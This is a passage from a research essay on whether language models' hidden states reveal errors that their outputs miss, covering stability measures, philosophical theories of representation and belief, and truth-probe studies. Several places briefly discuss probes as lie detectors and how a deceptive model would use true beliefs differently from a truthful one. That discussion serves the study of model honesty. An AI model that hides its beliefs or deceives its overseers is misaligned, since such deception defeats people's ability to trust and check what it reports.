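A value of 1 means the state did not move, and a value of 0.5 means it moved as far as the typical distance between two different facts.

Shi and colleagues took the items that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in their original form and asked about them in a way not used to calculate stability. The model was right on 83.8% of the high-stability items and 66.3% of the low-stability ones.

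That is a substantial difference, but much of it overlaps with what the outputs already reveal. These are AUROCs for predicting which answers would fail under a new way of asking:

| Information available to the predictor | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 0.599 | 0.715 |
| Outputs and item stability | 0.610 | 0.717 |
| Outputs and group stability | 0.615 | 0.726 |
| Outputs and both kinds of stability | 0.615 | 0.733 |

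Group stability measures whether the distances among all items of one type, such as questions about people's native languages, keep the same order when the way of asking changes. Every item in the group gets the same value, so the measure may help mostly by identifying harder types of question. An evaluator could also learn this from the model's past accuracy on each type.

Shi and colleagues also copied the hidden state from an original question into the model while it processed an altered version. In the last quarter of the layers, this restored the target answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the state came from a different question of the same type. The late states therefore carry the answer, but they come just before the output, so copying them should copy the answer whether or not stability makes a model reliable.

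Shi and colleagues stress that a stable state can also support a wrong answer. Gemma-3-1B solved 2% of the mathematics problems with an average stability of 0.68, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 76% with an average of 0.57. Self-consistent errors are likely to involve stable states, so stability may be least useful for detecting the errors that agreement among repeated answers also misses.

### Detecting, predicting and explaining fragility

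Detours and rephrasings test behaviour, so once someone has thought of them, anyone who can query the model can run them and count the failures. Detecting fragility therefore requires an idea of which changes matter, but not of what the system represents. In these studies, that idea came from knowledge of the subject, such as the fact that drivers meet closed roads and that users phrase the same question in many ways.

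Predicting where a system will fail is harder because the possible changes are endless. Knowing the training data was enough in the taxi case, but outsiders seldom know what a commercial model was trained on. Internal evidence could then be the best guide, as it is for the program that stores its times tables, but researchers can't yet read large networks nearly as well as they can read that program. The taxi probe suggested that all was well, and the stability measures added less than two points of AUROC. The work on orbits is more promising because the researchers used an internal diagnosis to work out what to change.

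Explanation is the most closely tied to internal organisation. If two deterministic systems respond differently to the same input, they must differ internally, but not necessarily in what they represent. An engineer who knows that one orbit model uses only the latest positions and another uses hundreds can predict how each will respond to a disturbance, without deciding whether either represents a force. By contrast, what a number represented did matter in the Ariane 5 failure, where a 16-bit number stood for the rocket's horizontal velocity.

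More cases like the rocket would support the third premise, that right and wrong answers differ in what the system represents. Suppose an evaluator established that a model answers questions about Obama from a general association with Chicago and has no state that represents his birthplace. The evaluator could then expect the model to answer "Chicago" to many other questions about Obama and cities, and could distrust those answers before finding any errors. Grading a few answers might support the same prediction, but only after the model had made some of the mistakes.

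## When an internal state represents something as true

To establish that a model has no state representing Obama's birthplace, an evaluator needs to know what would count as one. Correlation with the right answer isn't enough. The number of rings in a tree stump correlates with the tree's age, but the tree has no belief about its age that could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that signs of this kind cannot be false, because if smoke means fire in this sense, there must be a fire. A theory of representation has to explain how thoughts and sentences can be false.

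### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory, according to *Covariance II*, a chapter on his work. Suppose horses reliably cause a certain state in an animal's brain, and on a dark night a cow causes the same state. We would like to say that the animal has mistaken the cow for a horse. But cows on dark nights also reliably cause the state, so on this theory it means "horse or cow at night" and is accurate.

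Any mistake can be turned into a success in the same way, by adding its cause to the state's meaning, so no state would ever count as mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the meaning becomes a disjunction, a list joined by "or". Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984. Fred Dretske addressed the underlying difficulty in "Misrepresentation" (1986), and Fodor offered his own solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987).

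A finer measure of correlation makes the problem worse. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

Here H(R) is the entropy of the internal state, and H(R | z) is the average entropy that remains once the feature z is known. Suppose that in 100 nights the animal meets a horse on 50, a cow on 10 and neither on 40, and the state occurs on the 60 nights when the animal meets a horse or a cow. The state then carries 0.42 units of information about whether there is a horse, but 0.67 about whether there is a horse or a cow. If a state meant whatever it carried the most information about, this one would mean "horse or cow".

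A purely statistical account of a language model's errors has the same gap. In the Obama example, the model answers "Chicago" because "Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together. If the internal state behind that answer means whatever reliably produces the state, it may mean "a city closely associated with Obama", which is true of Chicago. We can call the answer a mistake only if we add that it is supposed to name Obama's birthplace. Readers can add this for the printed answer because they know the question, as in Rathkopf's account of hallucination as misrepresentation. The disjunction problem arises when the standard of correctness has to come from the model's own states, as the third premise requires.

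One proposed repair is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as daylight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this fails because, even in daylight, the image of a horse on the retina causes the state as reliably as the horse does. The repair therefore doesn't settle which of them the state represents, or whether it means "horse" or "horse in daylight".

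### What the state is for

Dretske appeals to function to solve a problem that Feser (2010) illustrates with a grandmother who has poor eyesight. She sees the dog on the mat and says that it is the cat. Her word "cat" still means cats, although a dog caused her to use it.

Ruth Millikan and others derive functions from natural selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts to survive. If the horse-detecting state helped an animal's ancestors to survive by indicating horses, its function is to indicate horses. When a cow triggers the state, it fails to perform its function, just as a heart can fail to pump. L'Hôte (2009) considers this ability to explain misrepresentation the main advantage of such theories over rivals like Fodor's.

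Learning might also create functions. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a bar while a light is on. As the rat learns, a brain state that indicates the light is on comes to cause pressing because it indicates this. In the philosopher Stephen Stich's summary of Dretske's theory, the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light and becomes at least a "proto-belief". This version suits language models because training strengthens whatever connections improve their output.

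However, a history of selection or training often fits several functions. Frogs snap at flies, which look to them like small black dots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the rival hypothesis that selection favoured frogs for locating black dots, which were usually flies. If so, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet makes no perceptual mistake. Altschul (2015) concludes that the disjunction problem is a serious weakness of function theories as well as causal ones. Carol Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't guarantee that misrepresentation is possible either. If an animal learned only from horses in daylight, a cow at night might have triggered the state even during training, so the training doesn't favour "horse" over "horse or cow at night".

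The frog's problem is especially acute for language models. Pretraining rewards states that help predict the next token. The state that produces "Chicago" might have the function of indicating a city in Obama's life, or of indicating which word tends to follow his name. If its function is to indicate the word, it can perform that function perfectly even when the answer is false. Post-training on graded answers gives more support to the view that such states have the function of indicating facts, but the same training history also fits the view that they indicate what graders approve.

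Another objection comes from a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence creates an exact physical copy of a human being. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* sets out the intuition that this Swampman's states have content. Millikan's theory implies that they have none, because they have no history of selection.

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained language model. The two networks would have the same hidden states, give the same answers and be equally reliable. Any probe that separated reliable from unreliable answers in one would do so equally well in the other. If only the trained network represents anything, then this separation can't require representation, because the probe also works on the network without it.

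### What the system does with it

Nicholas Shea's theory, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), gives a larger role to how the rest of the system uses a state. Yetman quotes him as saying that "correct and incorrect representation explains successful and unsuccessful behavior". Suppose the animal uses its state to find a herd of horses for protection. It succeeds when it finds horses and fails when it finds cows. If the state means "horse", we can explain both results, but if it means "horse or cow at night", we can't explain the failures.

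Yetman objects that the same representation can also produce consistent failure. Someone who uses an accurate map of Toronto with its compass rose pointing the wrong way will get lost repeatedly, but still has a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore requires only that a representation enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that small changes in conditions don't disrupt. This accommodates the misused map, but it drops the link to success that ruled out "horse or cow at night". A defender of Shea could instead say that the map's normal use fixes its content, even when someone misuses it.

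Discussing *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan adds that theories based on information or function can't pick out content as precisely as we assume thoughts do. A state that is related to cows is related in the same way to "cow stages", the momentary slices of a cow's life. This matters little for judging reliability, since there is a cow stage wherever there is a cow. The difference between a horse and a cow at night matters much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no generally accepted way to draw it without already assuming something about meaning.

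### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask the more practical question of when it is useful to treat a language model's internal state as a belief. They look for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its output.

Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering a choice between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is. A language model can't collect a dollar, but researchers can read and change every number inside it, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for beliefs there. They propose four conditions, which an internal state can meet to varying degrees. The cases below assume that researchers have a candidate state and a decoder, such as a probe, that reads it.

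| Condition | A case that passes | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the decoded values are mostly right where the model should know the answer | "Paris is the capital of France" comes out true and "Penguins can fly" false | Simple facts come out false as often as true |
| Coherence: the values respect logic and don't depend on wording | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same value | "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" both come out true |
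| Uniformity: one way of decoding works across subjects | A probe trained on cities also works on plants | Each subject needs a different probe |
| Use: the model relies on the state in a way that suits a belief | Changing the state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false makes the model choose a newspaper for a walk in the rain | The same change affects only how well the model tells dogs from horses |

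The accuracy condition resembles Donald Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language must first assume that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Likewise, Herrmann and Levinstein test for accuracy on settled facts rather than on questions such as the future of the economy. They consider requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, since a model trained on false text could reasonably believe falsehoods. They reject this because reasonableness is harder to test and true beliefs better explain why a model performs well.

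Most settled truths are also easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them. A probe that detected "most Westerners believe this" could look almost perfect on a test that uses settled truths, then classify a popular misconception as true. This is an experimental version of the disjunction problem. Adding varied examples can rule out some rival properties, as when negated sentences exposed the weakness of some early probes, but there is no obvious limit to the number of rivals.

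Coherence doesn't require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent state should mark exactly one of those two claims as true. Coherence alone doesn't show that a state represents truth, because popular opinion can be coherent too.

Requiring uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model could track truth in different ways for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. They cite weak evidence that current models lack strong uniformity, even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Better decoding methods could reveal a uniform scheme that simple probes miss.

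The use condition most directly separates representation from correlation, but it is hard to test in general because a truthful model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, yet behave quite differently. Showing that a state has no use is also hard. As Yetman points out, changing a state that the model uses may leave behaviour unchanged because another part of the network does the same job.

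The third premise needs an account of what it would be for a model to represent a sentence as true, and the four conditions provide one. But they don't support the premise's claim of necessity. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves say that measuring belief isn't always needed for trust, since reliable estimates of uncertainty could be enough in some contexts.

### The case for representations in language models

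Yetman sets the question of belief aside and argues that language models have representations in a more basic sense. A state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information. Someone who could use a map of Toronto only to mop up spilled milk couldn't exploit what it shows about streets.
3. Exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
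4. The state is part of the mechanism that causes this behaviour.

The rival explanation is that a model works like a look-up table, returning stored responses and failing on anything new. Yetman argues against it with two experiments. In one, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the tree of possible games. The model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games, compared with 99.99% for a model trained without the gap.

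In the other experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave a model sixty numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that each name was paired with a new code but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. When they shuffled the pairings randomly, it was 13%.

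These results count against exact retrieval, but not against every alternative to a map of the subject. Yetman considers a translation program that has never seen "kitty" but gives the French for "kitten" because the words share letter pairs. He counts the program's groupings of similar words as representations. This makes his conclusion easier to reach, but then a general link between Obama and Chicago might also count as a representation.

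Altering hidden states provides stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues found the part of the Othello model's hidden states that recorded whether a square was "mine" or "yours", and changed it. The model's predictions then matched the altered board instead of the one the moves had produced. This is close to what a theory of misrepresentation needs, since the model had an inaccurate state and acted on it. Late in the game, however, the model often computed its move before it computed the board. Nearly every empty square is a legal move by then, so the model could predict a legal move without first computing the board.

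The Manhattan taxi models show that one condition can hold without another. The hidden states of all three models carried information about location, but two of the models failed after small detours, so there is little evidence that those two behave robustly.

Even where all four conditions hold, the disjunction problem remains, because Yetman doesn't say what determines a representation's content. He also drops the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, arguing that the same representation can support success or failure. His argument gives good reason to think some models use internal stand-ins for features of their task, but it doesn't establish that a model has a state that stands for where Obama was born, or what would make that state wrong.

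### Meaning without representation

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that language models don't represent the world and that their sentences have meaning in another way. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains the meaning of a sentence by its role in inference. Understanding "This is an apple" includes knowing that "This is a fruit" follows. Speakers accept this inference without adding the premise that all apples are fruits. Arai and Tsugawa think language models are similar, because they learn inferences from how people use words, not from explicit rules of logic.

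On this account, calling a sentence true expresses a commitment to it and doesn't compare it with the world. Speakers settle among themselves which commitments are correct. People's ratings of a chatbot's answers during post-training are part of that process.

Their main argument against representation is a thought experiment. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably assert the false sentence. A text-only model has no guaranteed connection to the world, because people control the text it receives.

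This shows that bad training text can make a model wrong, but not that the model represents nothing. Any theory of representation has to allow for inaccurate representations. If a printer moved every street on a map of Toronto, it would be a bad map, but still a map of Toronto. Likewise, a child who heard only lies about apples would form false beliefs about apples.

If raters' agreement determines which answers are correct, a misconception they all share counts as correct, and the error again disappears. Brandom tries to avoid this kind of relativism by distinguishing what speakers treat as correct from what is correct. Applying that distinction to language models would require a standard of correctness other than the raters' approval.

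Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge other tensions, including that Brandom's theory deals in whole propositions while a network computes with continuous quantities. They also limit their argument to models that receive only text. In any case, a theory of what words mean doesn't explain how a network draws the right inferences. The network might use internal states of the kind Yetman describes to do so.

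### Doubts about degrees of confidence

A model could have beliefs without degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a mental state that helps cause behaviour, as it does in people. They consider the argument that credences best explain some abilities of language models, such as navigating an environment described in text. They reply that statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. A probe that predicts truth better than chance doesn't show that a model has credences either, because it could be detecting desires whose strength happens to correlate with truth.

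Even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may fail. When a model states "75%", software has drawn that number at random from several that it could have produced. Asking many times reduces the effect of chance, but the spread of answers then depends on the temperature T, which the user chooses. If x_k is the model's score for token k, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

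In the earlier birthplace example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.94. Raising the temperature to 2 would lower it to 0.67. The user can also restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, and then the model might answer "Chicago" every time. A credence shouldn't depend on the user's settings. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 with no restriction on tokens, since this reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. Even so, they see no established reason why the spread of answers should match the model's confidence.

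Reading a model's credence directly from its token probabilities requires a conversion rule. Suppose someone asks whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model gives these probabilities for its next word: "Yes" 0.70, "Absolutely" 0.05, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.03.

| Rule | Credence that he did |
|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.70 |
| Total for all words that mean yes | 0.75 |
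| Total for yes, divided by the total for yes and no | 0.88 |

None of these rules handles "Probably" well, since the word expresses a degree of confidence and also has its own probability as an output. Rewording the question can change all the numbers, even though the proposition stays the same.

These are good reasons not to equate any one of the numbers with a credence. They are weaker reasons to doubt that credences exist, because people's stated confidence also varies with the wording of a question. An evaluator can still use the numbers to sort answers.

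### Beliefs as patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett treats ascribing beliefs to a system as describing a pattern in what it does, which doesn't require first finding a particular internal state for each belief. He counts a pattern as real if it can be described more compactly than by listing every detail, even if the description has some exceptions.

Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. An observer can calculate the future of every cell, or notice a "glider", a small shape that travels diagonally, and predict where it will be. Dennett also imagines a chess computer built entirely from such shapes. An observer can predict its next move far more easily by asking what a good player would do than by calculating the cells.

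In the Obama example, someone who holds this kind of view, called an interpretationist, would ask the model more questions. If it also answers that Obama was born in Illinois and that no US president was born in Hawaii, then saying "It believes that Obama was born in Chicago" summarizes many of its answers and predicts new ones. If it instead answers that he was born in Hawaii, and gives "Chicago" only when asked for the city, then attributing that belief to it predicts its answers badly, and it would be better to describe the model as loosely associating Obama with Chicago.

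This suggests a modest answer to the disjunction problem. "The animal takes it for a horse and sometimes errs at night" may describe behaviour more compactly than a long disjunction covering every mistake. But Dennett accepts that two ascriptions can fit a system equally well, with no deeper fact that settles which is correct. Systematic mistakes could produce such a case, because a rule that includes them may be about as compact as one that treats them as exceptions.

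If Dennett is right, output statistics and representation are the same kind of thing. Ten answers to one question are a small sample of the model's behaviour, and a belief is a pattern across much more of it. The third premise would then require only that an evaluator study a wider range of behaviour. That is close to the rival view that a better statistic is enough, although choosing informative questions takes knowledge of the subject.

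Yetman thinks behaviour can't settle what a system represents. He imagines Maha, who drives from work to her children's school by a route she has never taken. She might have a map, or she might have tried every road or taken every right turn. Her arrival is compatible with all three. An interpretationist can reply that one trip is very little behaviour. Trying every road would usually take longer, and always turning right would fail if one of the turns were closed.

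Block's conversation machine is a harder case for Dennett, because on a purely behavioural view it would have the same beliefs as an intelligent speaker who gave the same replies. Block's argument makes that hard to accept, but an evaluator who cares only about right answers doesn't have to decide whether the machine has those beliefs.

The difference between behaviour and representation is therefore mainly one of evidence. A hidden state may help an evaluator judge how a model's pattern of answers continues beyond those already seen. An interpretationist can accept this and treat the hidden state as evidence of a belief, without claiming that the state is the belief.

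On any of these theories, a belief can be false. Suppose researchers find a state in a model that meets all of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and marks "Obama was born in Chicago" as true. The model's related answers are consistent with that claim, and changing the state changes them. The researchers have read the model's belief correctly, which could help them detect a lie if the model said something else. But the belief is false, and they would have to check where Obama was born to find that out.

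## Whether hidden states reveal errors that outputs do not

Researchers usually look for a state that a model might use to mark statements as true by starting with statements they already know to be true or false. They train a truth probe to label these statements "true" or "false", then measure how well it sorts new ones. If the probe succeeds where the model's answers and token probabilities fail, the hidden states contain information about errors that the outputs lack.

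### Training and checking a truth probe

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect statements, or questions with proposed answers, and label each one true or false.
2. Run the model on each text and record the hidden state at one layer and one position, often the last token.
3. Fit a linear probe to the hidden states and their labels.
4. Measure the AUROC on texts that played no part in the fitting.

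An even simpler probe separately averages the hidden states of true statements and those of false ones, then classifies a new statement by the nearer average. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rule came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained linear probe after the hidden states were reduced to a few dimensions. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69 and 100 gave 0.76.

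A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training set. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a probe on 15,090 labelled answers, each represented by a hidden state of 5,120 numbers. The probe ranked those answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999, but reached only 0.80 on new ones. Compressing each hidden state to 512 numbers before training raised the AUROC on new answers to 0.89.

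Even a high AUROC on new texts has several possible explanations, and each calls for its own control:

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Test on kinds of question that were absent from training | The probe learned a topic or a format |
| Choose the layer with training data only | One of many layers did well by luck |
| Train a classifier on the visible text alone | Wrong answers look different on the page |
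| Score the model's own token probabilities | The outputs already contained the information |
| Change the hidden state and observe the answer | The model makes no use of what the probe reads |

### Early claims of hidden knowledge

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) was an influential early paper claiming that a model's hidden states reveal whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell simple true statements from false ones, on six topics such as cities and animals, using the hidden states of two open models. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that this kind of probe failed on negated versions of its own training statements. A probe that detected truth would have reversed its answer when a statement was negated, so this one had learned something that merely correlated with truth in the original set.

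*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes of models' hidden states with the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. On science questions, GPT-J's probabilities favoured the right answer 84.1% of the time, and a probe did so 88.6% of the time. On a set of factual claims, the figures were 50.4% and 71.0%. Some researchers had taken gaps like these as a sign that models lie. Liu and colleagues found few cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, except on the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. Most disagreements arose where either the probe or the model had low confidence.

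The comparison also favoured the probe because it had learned from labelled answers and the model had not. When Liu and colleagues trained the smaller GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat a probe on the original version by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on factual claims. The probe still led by 1.7 points on a third dataset. Much of the probe's earlier advantage may therefore have come from labels rather than access to hidden states.

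Later work looked for what researchers call hidden knowledge, which is information about the right answer that can be read inside a model but is missing from its output. According to Villuri and colleagues, Hadas Orgad and colleagues probed the exact tokens of an answer in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) and reported that models sometimes encode a correct answer while generating a wrong one. To measure the gap, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues scored candidate answers to factual questions from both hidden states and token probabilities in *Inside-Out* (2025), and the hidden-state scores were better by a relative 40%. For example, if token probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 50% of pairs, hidden states would do so in 70%.

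### A model that always answered yes

Villuri and colleagues asked how much of such a gap can be recovered only with access to a model's internals. Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES to every question about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. In some, only two words were swapped, so that the module built successfully and the application passed its tests, rather than the application building and the module passing.

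The premises came in 30 logical structures. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on 29 of them, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. The probe's AUROC was 0.964. AUROC was much lower with text alone, at 0.759 for the overlap in wording between premises and conclusion and 0.642 for a general-purpose text encoder.

Valid conclusions tended to have a larger margin between YES and NO, so the output still carried information about validity even though every margin was above zero and the answer was always YES. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and an invalid one a margin of 2, a cut-off of zero gives YES for both, but the cut-off of about 2.93 that Villuri and colleagues fitted would separate them. Their cut-off raised accuracy on new structures to 81%.

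This repair needs token probabilities but no hidden states. It doesn't need labels if the evaluator knows that half the conclusions are valid, because a cut-off at the median margin worked equally well. Someone who can only exchange text with the model can get a similar result. Including four worked examples in the prompt moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and gave 81.4% accuracy. Letting the model write out its reasoning gave 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%.

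The probe's lead over the margin also shrank in larger models, from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion:

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The written answers of the largest model were worse than its margins because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

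A small lead in AUROC can still be useful. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 questions wrong, and the probe classified about 52 of them correctly. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, or about 60 errors, so about 30 of its errors must have been on questions the model answered correctly. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would therefore fix about 52 errors and introduce about 30.

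The misplaced cut-off also helps explain why small changes to a prompt can change accuracy so much. Across 90 combinations of prompt and model, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from the cut-off (rank correlation −0.93), while the ranking of conclusions changed much less. Some failures had another cause. When the prompt asked for the letters A and B instead of words, one model's ranking reversed almost completely, with an AUROC of 0.03. No cut-off can fix a reversed ranking, but an evaluator with a few labelled answers would notice the reversal and could reverse the scores.

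### Visible signs of error

Most claims about hidden knowledge come from studies of models that write their own answers, so the text itself may reveal errors. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and trained a classifier on ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 on new structures under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for a hidden-state probe. The models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, which an evaluator can see in the text.

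Automatic grading can add a false signal. If software marks an answer correct when it contains enough expected keywords, longer answers will pass more often, and any probe that picks up length will seem to detect correctness. Training and testing on different structures doesn't remove this problem, because the same grading rule applies to both.

Even the yes-or-no task contained a clue of this kind, since a negated conclusion can sound implausible by itself. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.962 with the premises and still reached 0.817 without them. For conclusions that swapped the roles of two participants, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, which is better evidence that the hidden states reflect a judgment about the premises.

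To remove the clue altogether, Villuri and colleagues designed a maze task. An ant starts at the centre of a grid, the prompt lists its moves, and the model must say whether the ant ends at a given point, such as (−3, 2). Every wrong point is the correct endpoint of another path with a similar number of moves, so the point alone gives nothing away. A probe that received only the point scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time:

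| Number of moves | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer paths, the model had probably not worked out where the ant ended, so neither method had much to detect. On the shorter ones, the probe's lead of 0.118 was larger than any in the logic task. Villuri and colleagues are therefore right that much apparent hidden knowledge is available in the outputs, but the shrinking lead on logic questions doesn't show that it shrinks on every task. Neither task involved recalling facts, so neither tests Gekhman and colleagues' 40% gap directly.

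### Popular misconceptions

A misplaced cut-off can't explain errors where the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. Common misconceptions are a likely source of such errors, and TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat them. Cho and colleagues paired the questions with correct and incorrect answers and scored the answers with several methods. On Mistral-7B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53, semantic entropy 0.55 and a probe 0.92.

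The probe's large lead on TruthfulQA did not extend to ordinary questions. On three standard datasets, P(True) for Qwen2-7B reached 0.93 to 0.95, and the rule based on two averages reached 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, the paper reports both 0.48 and 0.64 for this model's P(True), far below the probe's 0.94.

The TruthfulQA result could arise because the hidden states mark the popular answer as false or because they mark it as a well-known myth. The training text presumably contains many articles that debunk these claims, so a model could have learned both that people repeat a claim and that it is a myth. TruthfulQA's labels can't easily separate being false from being known as a myth. Cho and colleagues ruled out some simpler clues, such as answer length, which alone had an AUROC of 0.54.

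A probe that detects falsehood in general should work on datasets it was not trained on. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on average across the three standard datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, and its weights were almost perpendicular to those of the TruthfulQA probe. The hidden states for both datasets contained a usable difference between right and wrong answers, but the difference varied by dataset.

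Training the probe on several datasets at once raised its average on a standard dataset left out of training from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B. The Qwen2-7B average is still slightly below what P(True) achieved on the same datasets without a trained probe. An evaluator who has no labels for a new kind of question may do better by asking the model whether its answer is true than by applying a probe trained on other kinds of questions.

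Cho and colleagues also changed the hidden states of Qwen2-7B while it answered TruthfulQA questions. Moving them in the probe's "true" direction lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and moving them the opposite way raised it to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect. The model's answers therefore depend to some extent on what the probe measures, which is evidence for the use condition in Herrmann and Levinstein's account of belief. But a direction that represented "well-known myth" rather than truth could have the same effect on these questions.

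### Errors from a learned association

The invented Obama example left open whether hidden states would differ when a single association produces both a correct and an incorrect "Chicago". Cheang and colleagues tested this with 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata, each naming a subject and asking the model to complete a fact about it. They sorted the answers as follows:

1. If the answer matched Wikidata, they classed it as correct.
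2. For each wrong answer, they prevented the rest of the prompt from drawing on the subject's name, by blocking attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text.
3. They measured how far this changed the model's probabilities for the next token.
4. If the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, they called the error associated. Otherwise they called it unassociated.

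The measure in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the probabilities before and after the block and m is their average, it is

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

It is zero if the block changes nothing and ln 2, about 0.69, if the two distributions share no tokens. An answer of "Portland" that the model would give for almost any unfamiliar name should change little, while an answer of "Chicago" that depends on Obama's name should change a lot.

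LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers:

| What the detector reads | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
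| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Monthly Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The drop was large for every detector. On associated errors, the answer's probability was useless, and the best probe was better than chance but far from dependable. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true.

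The way they sorted the errors makes both columns harder to interpret. They defined unassociated errors by weak dependence on the subject's name, so a detector that uses attention to the name has a built-in advantage. Associated errors depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, which a probe could also use. If half of the correct answers fell below the cut-off and the rest depended on the name just as much as the associated errors, measured dependence alone would have an AUROC of 0.75. Some of the probe's 0.69 may therefore come from the sorting rather than from a sign of truth. Probes did better, at about 0.81, on the errors that Tan and colleagues selected because they repeat, so consistent errors aren't always as hard to detect as associated ones.

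A subject's page views, which are measured independently of the model, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. An evaluator could guess, without running LLaMA, that it would get an obscure person's birthplace wrong. Popularity fails to detect associated errors because those errors mostly concern famous subjects. Among the most popular subjects, 14% of the answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, while among the least popular, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors.

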